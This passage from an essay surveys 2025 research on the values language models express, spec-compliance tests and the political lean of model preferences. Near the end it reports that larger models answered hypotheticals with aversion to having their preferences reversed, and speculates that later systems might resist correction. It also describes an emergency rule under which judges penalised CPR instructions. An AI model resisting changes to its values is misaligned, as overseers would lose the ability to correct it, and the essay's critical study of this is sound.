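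A more modest use of models leaves the choice of standards to people. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score climate and sustainability policies on several criteria, then ranked the policies with a formula. They offer the result as a starting point for discussion. The model fills in a table like the one for the villagers' valley, and people can challenge a score, add a missing criterion or change the formula. The ranking still depends on how the formula combines the scores, but everyone can see the formula.

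### Standards in use and on paper

People don't usually ask a model to choose between a parrot and a legal right. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) identified the values models express in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. This is a better way than forced choices to learn which considerations a model raises when someone wants help. But it can't easily show what the model would give up for them, because most conversations don't make it choose.

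*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that required a choice between two conflicting principles. Models from different developers systematically prioritized different values. So the growing agreement that Mazeika and colleagues found has limits, which appear when two respectable standards recommend different things, as they do in the valley.

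The models broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most with each other. The study attributes much of this to contradictions and vagueness in the rules. If two rules require opposite answers and neither is ranked above the other, the model's answer will depend on something else in its training.

Developers' rules are the clearest case of people writing a standard into an AI. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow these rules. They wrote prompts for each rule and had a model from the same developer judge the answers. Anthropic's models complied about 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The rules used for Google's models came from Sparrow, an earlier research system, so Google's score may show little about what it now wants from its models.

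Some of the failures came from the rules themselves. OpenAI's rule on emergencies required models to give a disclaimer and general advice, without detailed instructions. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR might save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, which defeated the rule's purpose. A rule requiring an AI to recommend the most productive use of land could go wrong in the same way, and a perfect compliance score would show only that the AI had followed it.

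### Where the agreement comes from

In *Utility Engineering*, models' rankings became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train their models on much of the same text. A moral realist could still find some encouragement in the result, since we would also expect it if better reasoners were finding the right standard. But shared training text is a simpler explanation, and if it is correct, the models' agreement is not independent evidence for such a standard.

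This explanation fits well with a result from Mazeika and colleagues, who had models rank 150 proposals for American policy. Most of the models clustered together politically, in line with earlier reports that models lean left. A left-wing realist might see this as a discovery of which policies are really better, and a right-wing realist might attribute it to the training text, but the number of models that agree can't settle which of them is right. Northen and Wang's experiment also shows that a fairly small amount of extra text can change what a model chooses under pressure.

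Conclusions that share a source can still be true. Models also learned chemistry from human writing, and most of what they learned is right. If people have discovered some moral truths and written them down, models may have learned those too. Even then, the agreement would be evidence that models learned what people believe, and we would still need the original reasons for those beliefs.

Even a reliable account of today's models might not describe an AI successor, which could have a different design and learn from different material. In the forced choices, larger models were more averse to futures in which their preferences had reversed. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show models actively resisting change. But if the trend continued and later systems did resist, a standard that one of them picked up by accident could be hard to correct.

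For now, developers can change the standard. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's political bias fell, including in situations that weren't in its training. They built the assembly from U.S. census profiles, which may be a fair way to choose a standard for American policy. But the assembly would not represent the Afar if the same model had to decide who should use the Awash floodplain.
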